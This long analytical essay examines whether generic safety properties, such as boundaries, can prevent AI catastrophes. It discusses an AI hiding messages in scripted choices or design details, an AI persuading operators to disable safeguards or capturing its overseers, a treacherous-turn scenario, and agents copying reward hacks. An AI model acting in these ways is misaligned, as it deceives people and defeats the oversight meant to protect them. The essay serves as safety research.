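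Cederborg accepts that people can patch this particular hole. His main argument is that patching doesn't help against an AI cleverer than the people doing it, because the AI will look for the holes they can't find. He compares patching to keeping an AI in a box by fixing all the security flaws that humans can discover. This is the nearest unblocked strategy problem again, except that here the AI wants to cause harm, rather than causing it while pursuing something else.

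The comparison with a box is only partly right. A proof about boundaries covers every plan in the world model, including plans no human would think of, so the AI can't find a new way to violate a boundary undetected unless the model is wrong. But the proof can't rule out harm that violates no boundary. Cederborg's argument therefore applies to the specification more than to the verifier. It gives strong reason to expect further gaps but doesn't show that any of them leads to extinction.

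The argument assumes an AI that is cleverer than its designers, acts on its own and already wants to hurt Steve. Cederborg is thinking especially of an AI that successfully carries out humanity's extrapolated volition. In his thought experiment, a tiny group of people who believe that heretics deserve eternal torture ends up controlling what the AI does. He would rather prevent the AI from wanting to hurt Steve, by giving each person meaningful influence over the preferences the AI adopts about that person. He also says that boundaries may be useful against less powerful systems and when no clever AI is trying to hurt anyone.

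Dalrymple's plan tries to avoid creating that situation. The compilation quotes his proposal to keep superintelligent capabilities in a box and extract only plans that solve bounded tasks, last for a limited time and verifiably meet the safety criteria. This gives a malicious system fewer opportunities than an AI that governs the world indefinitely, but it could still choose the most harmful plan that meets those criteria. Cederborg's AI is therefore a fair test of the coverage claim, even if no sensible developer would deploy it.

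### Too narrow to protect or too wide to live with

Another commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* argues that these failures follow a pattern. He suspects that, for any definition of a boundary, it would be relatively easy either to find simple ways to torture or destroy a person without crossing it, or to show that people couldn't live with it. He concludes that no reasonably precise definition can both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety.

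To illustrate the second failure, he imagines someone who claims all of Ohio as his boundary because he would be safe if nobody entered it. But millions of people cross that boundary by going to work, and any of them could make the same claim. They would have to agree on which crossings everyone implicitly accepts, and those agreements, rather than the boundaries, would determine what counts as a violation. A more modest extension has the same problem: if two neighbours both include the town's bakery in their boundaries, whichever of them buys the last loaf violates the other's.

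One respondent argues that the dilemma may hold for most definitions, but nobody has shown that it holds for all. They suggest replacing the single line around each person with many overlapping boundaries of different weights. The boundary around the body would count most, and those around a friendship or a family would count less. Lakin answers that people don't value most of the boundaries one could draw, so somebody has to choose the weights. The respondent also doubts that this approach avoids having to work out humanity's extrapolated volition. If it doesn't, it would lose much of the simplicity that made boundaries attractive.

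Dalrymple's package keeps the boundary narrow, as in the first half of the dilemma, and relies on the constructive goals for the rest. The dilemma is therefore a good argument against using boundaries alone, but a weaker one against the whole list.

A more technical version appears later in the thread. Lakin had said he could see how to state properties of the boundary itself but not of anything inside it. A commenter conjectured that someone will prove that a randomly chosen property of the boundary is very likely either to let adversaries damage what is inside or to be so strict that it does damage itself. People don't choose properties at random, so a proof wouldn't settle the matter, but it would be a reason to write some properties about the inside. In the toy model, a rule that Alice's reserve must never fall below 10 days would forbid the AI from burning the shops, even though the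 rule doesn't mention food or shops, but it would also require the AI to feed her if she went on hunger strike.

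## Harm through persuasion and information

Food and air are measurable, so when the boundary rule fails to protect them, someone can add a rule that does. It is harder to write such a rule for speech. Speech reaches a mind through ordinary hearing and reading, which the boundary rule leaves open, and it uses too few resources for a limit on energy or money to stop it. Its effect also depends on the listener, since the same sentence may bore one person and panic another.

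### Two advertisements

Three of the seven cases Dalrymple was asked about under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* involve speech. In the first, one person distracts another by talking, which Dalrymple says is probably not a violation.

The other two are about advertising. Suppose Alice has just seen an advertisement that makes her likely to accept a bad trade, and an AI that knows this offers her the trade. Dalrymple says this is "definitely not" a violation, because the AI exploits a tendency it did nothing to corrupt. If the AI also showed her the advertisement, his answer is "maybe", depending on whether a model of typical human interactions predicts the advertisement's effect on her decisions. An unprecedented "superstimulus" would count as a violation because the model would fail to predict its effect, but a familiar sales trick would not.

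This makes past practice the standard, but Dalrymple says existing patterns in advertising are "already pretty bad". An AI could also combine familiar tricks far more skilfully than any salesperson. Dalrymple calls advertising a "weak point" of boundaries and says that preventing psychological harm, including harm from superhuman persuasion, requires additional criteria.

### Changing a mind without breaking it

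In the online discussion of the 2024 guaranteed-safe AI paper, a critic asked what specification would allow an AI to "radically change my ideas" without driving the critic insane. The critic thought boundaries could not separate desirable mental influences from undesirable ones.

It is hard to write a generic rule that forbids harmful persuasion but allows legitimate changes of mind. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe after weeks with a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. On its advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. A student who gives up her religion after a month of reading philosophy also changes her mind radically, and like Torres she does so by reading words she chose to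 read. A limit on how far beliefs may move would forbid both changes. A rule that beliefs may move only towards the truth would need a verifier that could determine the truth about religion.

Dalrymple didn't offer a specification that separates the two. He replied that until someone solves ambitious value alignment (giving an AI human values as a whole), highly capable systems should influence minds only by achieving agreed goals in the world. He would avoid the critic's question by not letting such systems converse with people.

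### Scripts and agreed results

Dalrymple's simplest proposal is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Supervising AIs of roughly human ability, isolated in a sandbox, would examine each proposed action and reject any they could interpret as a meaningful message. A milder version allows a fixed script. His example is a fleet of robots that install solar panels and talk to people only in a highly structured way.

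Restricting a robot to a script protects ordinary listeners much better than it prevents leaks. People can check every scripted sentence in advance, which they can't do with free conversation, and a householder who hears only "Please keep off the roof" is unlikely to suffer psychological harm. But the robot can still send information through its choice of sentences. If it has 16 approved sentences, each choice can convey 4 bits. By speaking 50 times a day, it could send 200 bits, or about 25 characters of text, to an accomplice who knew the code.

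Influence through agreed results is harder to check. If the robots make electricity cheaper, people may change their minds about solar power, and nobody would object. But Dalrymple acknowledges that a malicious system might hide harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design, then prove that the design meets its specification. He expected to reduce this risk to an acceptable level by penalizing the system during training for complicated designs and for heavily biased choices among equally complicated ones. He wanted to fund an experiment on this by the end of 2025.

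The critic was not reassured by the claim that a malicious superintelligence could manipulate people "only" indirectly. It might mislead them by leaving something out, which wouldn't necessarily make a design more complicated. An experiment could test for hidden messages, but finding none wouldn't guarantee that there were none.

### Definitions of deception

Dalrymple also suggests a formal criterion for deception by a writer called Mariven. He notes that applying it would require modelling human mental states as beliefs about the world, which isn't entirely accurate.

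*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) defines deception for causal models that include agents' decisions. Roughly, an agent deceives someone by intentionally causing her to believe something false that the agent does not itself believe. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that the definition replaces belief with "acceptance", which researchers can test from behaviour without looking inside minds. For example, Alice accepts that her tap water is clean if she drinks it as though she were certain it was clean, and would act differently if she saw that it was dirty.

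This definition requires a false belief about a particular statement. In 2025, the philosopher Christian Tarsney proposed a broader one (quoted in Thormann 2026) that also covers true but misleading statements. On his definition, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move the listener's beliefs away from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". Applying it requires defining those conditions and working out what she would believe under them. For the student reading philosophy, this is close to working out her extrapolated volition.

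Formal criteria for deception can also produce odd results. The criterion in *Formalizing Deception* may count it as deceptive to say that an innocent murder suspect was the last person seen with the victim, even when this is true. It may also class a set of observations as deceptive when no smaller part of the set is, so a verifier couldn't approve a conversation by approving each sentence separately.

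Even a perfect definition of deception would not cover every form of manipulation. Cohen (2020) identifies a kind of manipulation that causes false beliefs without deceiving anyone, in *Manipulation and Deception*. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) instead focuses on the process of persuasion, including whether it circumvents a person's rational decision-making. This approach seems closer to capturing the difference between Torres and the student.

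Chandra and colleagues show that perfect reasoning isn't a complete defence. They simulate a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In the simulation vaccines are safe, but she starts undecided about this. In each of up to 100 rounds, she voices an opinion and the chatbot picks one of two relevant facts to tell her. Each fact has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth.

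A chatbot that picks at random gives her a misleading fact 40 per cent of the time. Now suppose it only ever reports true facts but always picks one that supports her opinion if it can. When she says vaccines are dangerous, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports her is

1 − 0.6² = 0.64

If she assumes that the chatbot picks facts at random, each misleading fact multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. If she hears twelve more misleading facts than reassuring ones, she goes from even odds to over 99 per cent confidence that vaccines are dangerous. The chatbot has no aim except to agree with her, and everything it tells her is true.

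Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her and tries to estimate how often it does. She became certain of something false less often than a user who was unaware of the flattery, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot at most levels of flattery. She found it harder to detect flattery when the chatbot selected true statements than when it made things up.

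### Counting choices instead of judging words

Ammann suggests limiting how much information the system can convey, which requires no theory of minds. The verifier proves that a solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The system can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit. If requiring a unique solution is too strict, the verifier can instead cap the entropy of the choice, which measures how much information the choice could carry.

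For equally likely options, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options.

| What the system can choose | Information it can convey |
|---|---|
| Whether to give the only correct answer or decline | 1 bit |
| One of 8 equally good designs | 3 bits |
| One of 1,048,576 equally good designs | 20 bits, enough for two characters of ordinary text |
| A design with 100 independent details, each with 1,048,576 equally good versions | 2,000 bits, enough for 250 characters |

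The limit has to include everything the system controls. If the system can also choose which second of an hour to answer in, that adds nearly 12 bits, so operators should release answers at a fixed time. The bits also add up across questions, so a thousand questions with unique answers allow up to 1,000 bits.

Few engineering problems have a single correct solution. The operators could create one by asking for the cheapest acceptable design and settling ties alphabetically. But the verifier would then have to prove that no cheaper design exists, which is often much harder than proving that a given design works. Alternatively, if someone could list all the acceptable designs, the operators could remove the system's choice by picking one with a lottery that the system can't influence.

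### Dangerous answers and useful silences

An information limit controls what a system can add to an answer, but it provides no protection if the correct answer is dangerous. Suppose someone asks for the two prime numbers whose product protects a bank's encrypted messages. Only one pair is correct, so a proof of uniqueness is possible and the system has at most one bit of choice, but whoever receives the answer can still read the messages.

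The same applies to instructions for a weapon, although the boundary rule can cover some of these cases. Suppose Carol asks an AI how to make a poison and uses the answer to kill Alice. Dalrymple's definition counts any boundary violation that the AI's action causes, so Alice's death counts if Carol couldn't have killed her without the answer. But to prove that the system never causes such a death, the verifier would need a world model that predicts what Carol will do, and Ammann concedes that the approach handles individual decisions poorly.

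Operators could instead control who asks questions and which questions reach the system. This is practical for a laboratory with a few trusted users, but someone must decide which subjects are dangerous, and the answer to a harmless question about water treatment may help a poisoner.

A one-bit limit also allows persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a rational judge who convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, a complete investigation would produce 30 convictions.

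The prosecutor does better with a cruder test whose one-bit result is "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half the people with that result are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She knows how the test works and why the prosecutor chose it, but she still has no better option than convicting.

A system that can only answer or decline can also influence people by choosing when to decline. If a town builds only the flood defences that the system proves sound, the system could steer the town away from a sound design by declining to answer about it. Each proof would be correct, but the town's choices would follow the system's goals. People could guard against this by treating a refusal as no evidence either way and asking a second system.

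### How far AI systems change minds

Whether these gaps could lead to catastrophe depends partly on how persuasive AI systems are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In one, elite debaters, including four world champions, argued for British policy positions they had chosen and researched. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved listeners' agreement 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

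The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

This is encouraging for generic communication limits. A cap on words and speed requires no definition of deception, and it measurably reduces persuasion, though only to the level of a champion debater.

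After five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after one month.

People also act on what an AI tells them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In the second, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. A specification that tracks only beliefs could therefore miss much of an AI's influence on behaviour.

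All of these participants had agreed to talk to an AI for a study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. It assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. One version argued covertly against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject arose naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. Four in ten users of the covert version never encountered the subject. Users of that version were also more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

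These experiments measure ordinary influence. They are evidence against a chatbot being able to quietly convert a whole population, at least through occasional remarks, but catastrophe might require persuading only one person with the right access. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of talking any given operator into disabling a safeguard. If it talks to 300 operators who decide independently, it has a 95 per cent chance of persuading at least one. The average shift in opinion on a policy question is of little use for estimating the chance of persuading an operator. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention the related danger of a misaligned AI swaying the people who audit it, but they didn't test this.

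The delusion cases show that conversation can do severe harm without anyone intending it. Chandra and colleagues cite a support group's count of almost 300 cases, and reports that link serious ones to at least 14 deaths. The count doesn't show how often this happens or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) questions the popular name but agrees that flattery can detach a user's beliefs from the reality they share with others. The cases are evidence of serious harm to individuals, well below the threshold of a catastrophe.

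### The price of a ban

Banning conversation would block persuasion more directly than any other proposal, but it would also rule out most present uses of AI. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. A system that isn't allowed to explain, advise or answer a follow-up question can't tutor a child or help a patient understand a diagnosis.

Dalrymple accepts this drawback for highly capable systems because, he argues, world-changing economic growth doesn't require people to have direct access to them. Ammann also leaves chatbots out of the approach.

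The ban's drawbacks depend on where its threshold is set. Ammann places the danger at the point where systems may be able to model and exploit human psychology. If out-arguing world champions is enough to meet that threshold, chatbots already in public use meet it. A higher threshold would exclude them, but it would require a way to test for dangerous persuasion without letting the system persuade anyone of something dangerous.

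Dalrymple himself turned away from formal verification, a change he announced in April 2026 when he left ARIA. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* describes this change. He now asks AI models why they behave as they do and analyses their answers, which the podcast Your Undivided Attention compares to a therapist's work. His earlier ban would rule out such interviews with any autonomous superhuman system.

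## Slow catastrophes and catastrophes caused by many systems together

A commenter on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* described to Lakin a scenario in which an AI causes human extinction without using force or persuasion. The AI automates the entire economy and waits until people can no longer run civilisation themselves. Then it stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive, and they die out. The commenter called this "an evil treacherous turn" that would still respect everyone's boundaries.

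### An economy that stops

The commenter is right about boundaries. People die because deliveries stop, as when the AI burned the food in Alice's shops, so infiltration stays at 0 bits.

A reversibility rule looks more promising, but it is hard to say which action would break it. Suppose a country needs 10,000 trained people to run its power grid by hand, and has 40,000 when the AI takes over. If nobody trains replacements and 5 per cent of those remaining retire each year, the number falls below 10,000 in the 28th year. The AI does nothing that year that it did not do in the first, and it never makes anyone retire. A rule that 10,000 people must always be able to run the grid would cover this case. But this is a bespoke property, and someone would have to write others for farms, hospitals and water treatment.

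Dalrymple's verdict on the withheld cure is a bigger problem, because it takes the AI doing nothing as the baseline. Once everyone depends on the AI to survive, everyone would die if it did nothing, so the AI's stopping has no counterfactual impact when measured against that baseline.

The answer changes if the comparison starts earlier, with a world in which nobody ever deployed the AI. Compared with that world, a plan to automate everything and then stop kills billions of people. But a verifier could detect this only if the world model covered the decades that the whole plan takes. Dalrymple's high-level policy runs for perhaps a week, and each new week could begin with a new baseline. His time limit could also cause the catastrophe, if a system that everyone depends on switches off on schedule. Constructive goals such as food and clean water would forbid stopping, but only while they still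 apply to the AI.

### Whether stopping would break a promise

Lakin tentatively suggested that an AI that agreed to support people and then broke the agreement would be stealing. The reasoning is that if Alice makes Bob a promise, she gives him something he builds his plans on, so she violates his boundary if she takes it back on terms they never agreed to.

This turns an omission into an act that the boundary rule could forbid, but only if the AI made a promise. People could come to depend on automated farms by buying the cheapest food, and an AI that sells them food has not thereby promised to keep selling it. Even a written contract might let either side leave with 90 days' notice. If the AI gave that notice and then stopped supplying food, it would break no promise, but a population that had forgotten how to farm would still starve.

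Neither Critch's measure nor Dalrymple's definition has a variable for what one party owes another, so the world model would also need a record of agreements and a way to interpret them. Alternatively, people could write the promise into the specification as a requirement that the AI keep essential services running until someone else has shown they can take over. That would stop the commenter's AI. But the requirement doesn't follow from boundaries, and it protects people only from suddenly losing those services, so they could still go on depending on the AI indefinitely.

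### Gradual disempowerment

Such dependence could become a catastrophe even without a hostile AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the world through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well. They note that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but think the systems' need for human work may matter more.

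| | What ties it to people now | How AI could loosen the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. | Firms use AI instead of workers, who then have less to spend. |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so an idea that ruins its followers tends to die out. | AI systems create ideas and pass them on to each other. |
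| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and the last two can refuse orders. | Governments tax the profits from AI, and use AI in offices, police forces and armies. |

As these ties weaken, people's deliberate steering also becomes less effective, because they have less money to spend and less to withhold from the state. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI can supply it more efficiently.

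The damage then spreads from one system to another. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Attempts to repair the damage can also spread it. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they depend on its payments and it no longer needs their taxes, so they have less power over it.

The process could end in two ways. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but lose their say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses outbid them. Dalrymple counts a permanent loss of influence as a catastrophe, in the form of his "economic squeeze".

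Kulveit and colleagues point out that this can happen "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification". Suppose an accountancy firm replaces 20 clerks with an AI that satisfies every property on Dalrymple's list. The AI violates nobody's boundary, uses little electricity and runs for a week at a time, and the firm could rehire the clerks. If a million firms do the same, 20 million people lose their jobs, even though each firm has correctly proved that its AI satisfies the properties.

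Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one assume that technology determines what society does. In them, he says, all feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and push back. He also thinks the expectation of extremely powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives.

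Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they argue that competition and AI-assisted policing would weaken it. The objection gives less support to the claim that a few generic safety properties can cover AI catastrophes, because people who interrupt disempowerment by organising are protected by politics rather than by any property of the AI systems.

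Another view is that people could live on what they own. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, describes the future he takes his guest to be imagining, in which AIs do basically all the work and people live off income from land or companies they own. In this future, the AIs have become part of the human property system because earlier ones had to work with people. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough to keep power. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Owners also need courts and police to protect their property, and AI might be running both.

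### Production webs

Critch had earlier described a similar process that ends in extinction, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his first story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from the rest of the economy.

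The companies' workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that it is hard to prove in court that consumers have been harmed. Boards and regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, and by the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

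In a second version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules either relax them or decline in importance. Every version ends the same way. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone can take the lead. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Fixing or shutting down one AI system or company may therefore not be enough, because another can take over its role.

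Good behaviour by one system might not help much either. In *An LLM-based “exemplary actor”*, Leventov (2023) argues that an ethical AI should withdraw from situations in which it can't find an acceptable way to win. If the economy itself is such a situation, withdrawing puts the AI at a disadvantage, and a less scrupulous system could take its business.

The catastrophe in Critch's stories could happen even if each company's AI truly served its shareholders. One objection is that such companies could be just as automated and efficient as those in the stories, and their shareholders need oxygen. But if 10,000 companies each cause a ten-thousandth of the damage, shareholders who order one company to stop lose its profits and save almost no oxygen, so they would have to act together. Dalrymple's goal of a hospitable atmosphere would also have to bind the companies as a group to prevent this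 ending, because no single company makes the air unbreathable.

This loss of control may not require competition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with no misaligned final goal, constrained to protect human welfare, could rationally bring it about. Its welfare objective may barely penalize capturing the people who oversee it. If so, putting one AI in charge under an international agreement would remove the competitive pressure but leave the AI's incentive to capture its overseers.

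### Power that people gain lawfully

Nobody in Critch's stories wants the outcome, but a small group that wanted permanent power might obtain it through AI systems that obey the law. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an artificial general intelligence with the wrong goals is likely to seize power, while one that does what its operators want gives them the means to cause a catastrophe themselves. People might avoid both outcomes with luck, but the paper argues that the risk is unacceptably high either way.

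*Liberty by Design* points out that institutions often avoid illegal acts because their employees might refuse to carry them out or tell the public. Replacing all those employees with obedient AI systems could remove this check, which people rarely notice. Suppose a minister needs 500 officials to carry out an improper order, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing or going to the press. The chance that at least one will do so is over 99 per cent. If 500 copies of one AI model do the work, they may all make the same decision, so the chance of any objection could be as low as 1 per cent.

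The boundary rule would stop AI soldiers from shooting protesters, unless someone had added an exception for policing. But a government can entrench itself with very little violence. It can redraw electoral districts, withhold broadcasting licences, audit the opposition's donors and extend its own term of office. An AI could prepare all of these measures without violating anyone's boundary. Requiring orders to be lawful does not help either if the people giving them also write the law.

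A generic rule against concentrating power would have to distinguish a landslide election from a coup, since both transfer a great deal of power. A rule written for a particular system could be more practical. For example, an AI that runs the army's payroll might refuse to change it unless the government and an independent court had both signed the order. As with the signed DNA orders, a proof that the AI follows the rule would not show that the signers judged well.

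### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

The coverage claim is about one system at a time, so even if it is true of each of a million systems, they could still cause a catastrophe together.

A property composes if a group of systems has it whenever every system in the group does. Unlike resource limits, "never writes to this file" composes, because if no program in a group writes to the file, the group doesn't either.

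Suppose a river carries 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour, and a generic limit lets each AI system take 5. One system takes 0.5% of the flow, and its verifier correctly finds no danger to anyone downstream. If 200 systems each take their full allowance, the river runs dry. The limit also gives a company a reason to split one large system into several small ones, since each would get its own allowance.

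Small risks add up too. Suppose each AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. If a million of them run independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. To bring the total below 1 per cent, each system's chance would have to be about one in a hundred million.

The 63 per cent figure depends on the systems failing independently. If they are copies of one model and either all fail or all work, the yearly chance of any failure falls back to one in a million, but a failure would then affect all million systems at once. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that people may not notice such a failure. Agents with the same weakness can all reach the same wrong answer with high confidence, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

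When nobody knows how the failures are related, the safe method is to add the risks. For n systems with a risk of ε each, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is at most nε. For a million systems with a risk of one in a million each, this bound is 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. The sum also includes only catastrophes that one system causes alone. In the river example, each system's chance of drying up the river by itself is zero, so the sum is also zero.

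### Proofs that rely on other systems

In the early 1980s, computer scientists developed a method for such problems, called assume-guarantee reasoning, to verify programs that run at the same time. It involves proving what each system guarantees under stated assumptions about its surroundings, then checking that the other systems' guarantees make those assumptions true.

The proof about the town's pump already has this form. It guarantees that the tank's level stays between 10 and 100, assuming that the town draws between 5 and 15 an hour. Suppose a second AI now controls the draw and guarantees to keep it between 5 and 15, assuming that the level is between 10 and 100. Each guarantee then depends on the other, but both hold if the tank starts within its range, because an acceptable level now ensures an acceptable draw over the next hour, which ensures an acceptable level at the end of that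 hour.

The same reasoning can fail for promises to do something eventually. If one AI promises to supply electricity once it has water, and another promises to supply water once it has electricity, both can keep their promises while the town they serve gets neither. Constructive goals can take this form, so they need a different kind of proof.

Suppose people downstream need 400 cubic metres of the river's water an hour. The AI systems can then take 600 in total, so each proof would assume that the other systems take no more than 595. Someone could make this true by issuing only 120 permits. But they would need to know about everything else that draws on the river, including farmers who use no AI, and check the total again whenever a new user started drawing water.

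Gradient Institute (2025) studies groups of agents governed by an organisation, which can in principle keep track of them all. Nobody has such control over a national economy. The accountancy firm's AI may be harmless if plenty of other work remains for people, but no one guarantees that it will. A proof could at least state this assumption, but making it true would take a government or an agreement among a very large number of firms.

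### Agents that influence each other

Systems can also change how other systems behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and many copied a cheat even when the record showed it had failed review. In larger networks, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated.

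The tasks were narrow, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The spread was also limited, since no agent in the large networks cheated on a second problem. But for most of the models, good behaviour when working alone was a poor guide to behaviour in a group. A proof could do better than a test, because it can cover every message an agent might receive. It would have to include messages from agents that misbehave, since a proof that assumed honest teammates would no longer apply after the first cheat.

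### Boundaries for institutions

Supporters of boundaries could extend them beyond individuals. Critch's examples in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* include national borders and the separation between social groups that have stopped associating. When Lakin suggested that boundaries might also cover nations and institutions, Dalrymple agreed "to first order". An AI that changed the results in a parliament's voting system would then violate the parliament's boundary, even if it didn't affect any member's mind.

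But gradual disempowerment mostly happens with an institution's consent. If a ministry buys advice from an AI, dismisses half its staff and then buys more advice, it has let the AI across its boundary each time. The companies in a production web are institutions too, so a rule that protected every institution could stop regulators from shutting them down.

Someone therefore has to choose which institutions to protect. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* notes that the boundaries of communities vary with culture and local law. The commenter sees a practical advantage in this, because developers could build systems to respect the boundaries that the law already protects. But the property would then be less generic, and lawmakers could change it.

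Dalrymple's most ambitious aim, a rule against excluding humans from cooperation, comes closer to addressing the problem. He suggests using boundaries to identify the people in a world model, then requiring the AI to treat them as players in a cooperative game, even if it could predict them well enough to treat them as background characters. He says he hasn't thought much about the idea.

How the game divided the gains would matter. One standard rule, the Shapley value, pays each player the average of what they add over all the orders in which the players could join. Suppose Alice can produce nothing alone, and an AI can produce 100 units with or without her help. She then receives nothing. If she owns land the AI needs, so that they can produce 100 units together but nothing apart, she receives 50. Under this rule, the game would protect people whose work had lost its value only if they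 kept something the AI needed, such as property or a right of veto.

### Limits on totals and short approvals

A more direct remedy is to limit totals. Regulators could cap the water or computing power that all AI systems use together and issue permits for shares of that total. They could also try to limit AI's overall influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and what fraction of major corporate decisions they make. A country could cap any of these.

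However, Kulveit and colleagues expect limits of this kind to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. If only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence.

Another answer is to approve each deployment for a short time and then review it, as Dalrymple's time limits would allow. But reviewers could miss a slow decline if they compared each week only with the one before. If people's ability to do essential work without AI fell by 0.1 per cent every week, no single week would look alarming, but after 20 years they would have only about 35 per cent of their original ability.

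Reviewers could avoid this by comparing each week with a fixed starting date. They must also be free to say no, which requires that people can manage without the system. Regular drills would test whether people can do so. For example, engineers could run the power grid without AI for one day a month.

Proponents can also argue that these risks are a problem for governance, and that a specification for one AI system is not meant to prevent them. Researchers who worry about such risks partly agree. Critch wants to give each system the right preferences, but also to reduce competitive pressure and design more cooperative ways for companies and AI systems to interact. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) predicts that much of the work will be managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's basic needs.

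Dalrymple's original plan assumes much of this governance from the start. The plan is for one AI, or a coordinated group of AIs, governed by international agreement. The same people would oversee every system, so the specification could limit totals across all of them. If many separate owners deploy AI, a list of properties for each system could at best rule out catastrophes that one system causes by itself. Preventing the others would depend on institutions, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

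## Whether strict properties leave a useful system

The list of safety properties in the deontic sufficiency hypothesis has to be feasible as well as sufficient. In the discussion of the 2024 paper, the critic who asked about radical changes of mind doubted that it could be both. The critic accepted that some simple properties might guarantee safety if taken to an extreme, but thought a system under such limits would probably do nothing useful.

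### Paralysis and lock-in

The critic was thinking of a system that must satisfy many possible definitions of harm at once, because nobody knows which is right. Suppose there are 200 definitions, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of forbidding any given harmless action. The chance that the action passes them all is 0.98^200, or about 1.8 per cent. A plan that needs five such actions would almost never pass.

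If doing nothing also violates some of the definitions, the system might instead work out which future involves the least harm and force the world to follow it. The critic pointed out that this future need not be good, since the definitions describe only what to avoid.

Dalrymple agreed that the approach would most likely fail by producing a system that does nothing. That failure is mild, because an idle system causes no catastrophe unless people already depend on it, but its owners would be tempted to loosen the specification. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, warn that when a safety measure reduces performance, developers may cut corners to stay competitive. Kolly and Segerie expect that even if the full plan worked, major laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year.

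Dalrymple thinks a system could still do some valuable tasks under strict properties. His example is scripted solar-panel robots, which would have to work without harming animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures. He concedes that such tasks may not be enough to end the period of greatest danger from AI.

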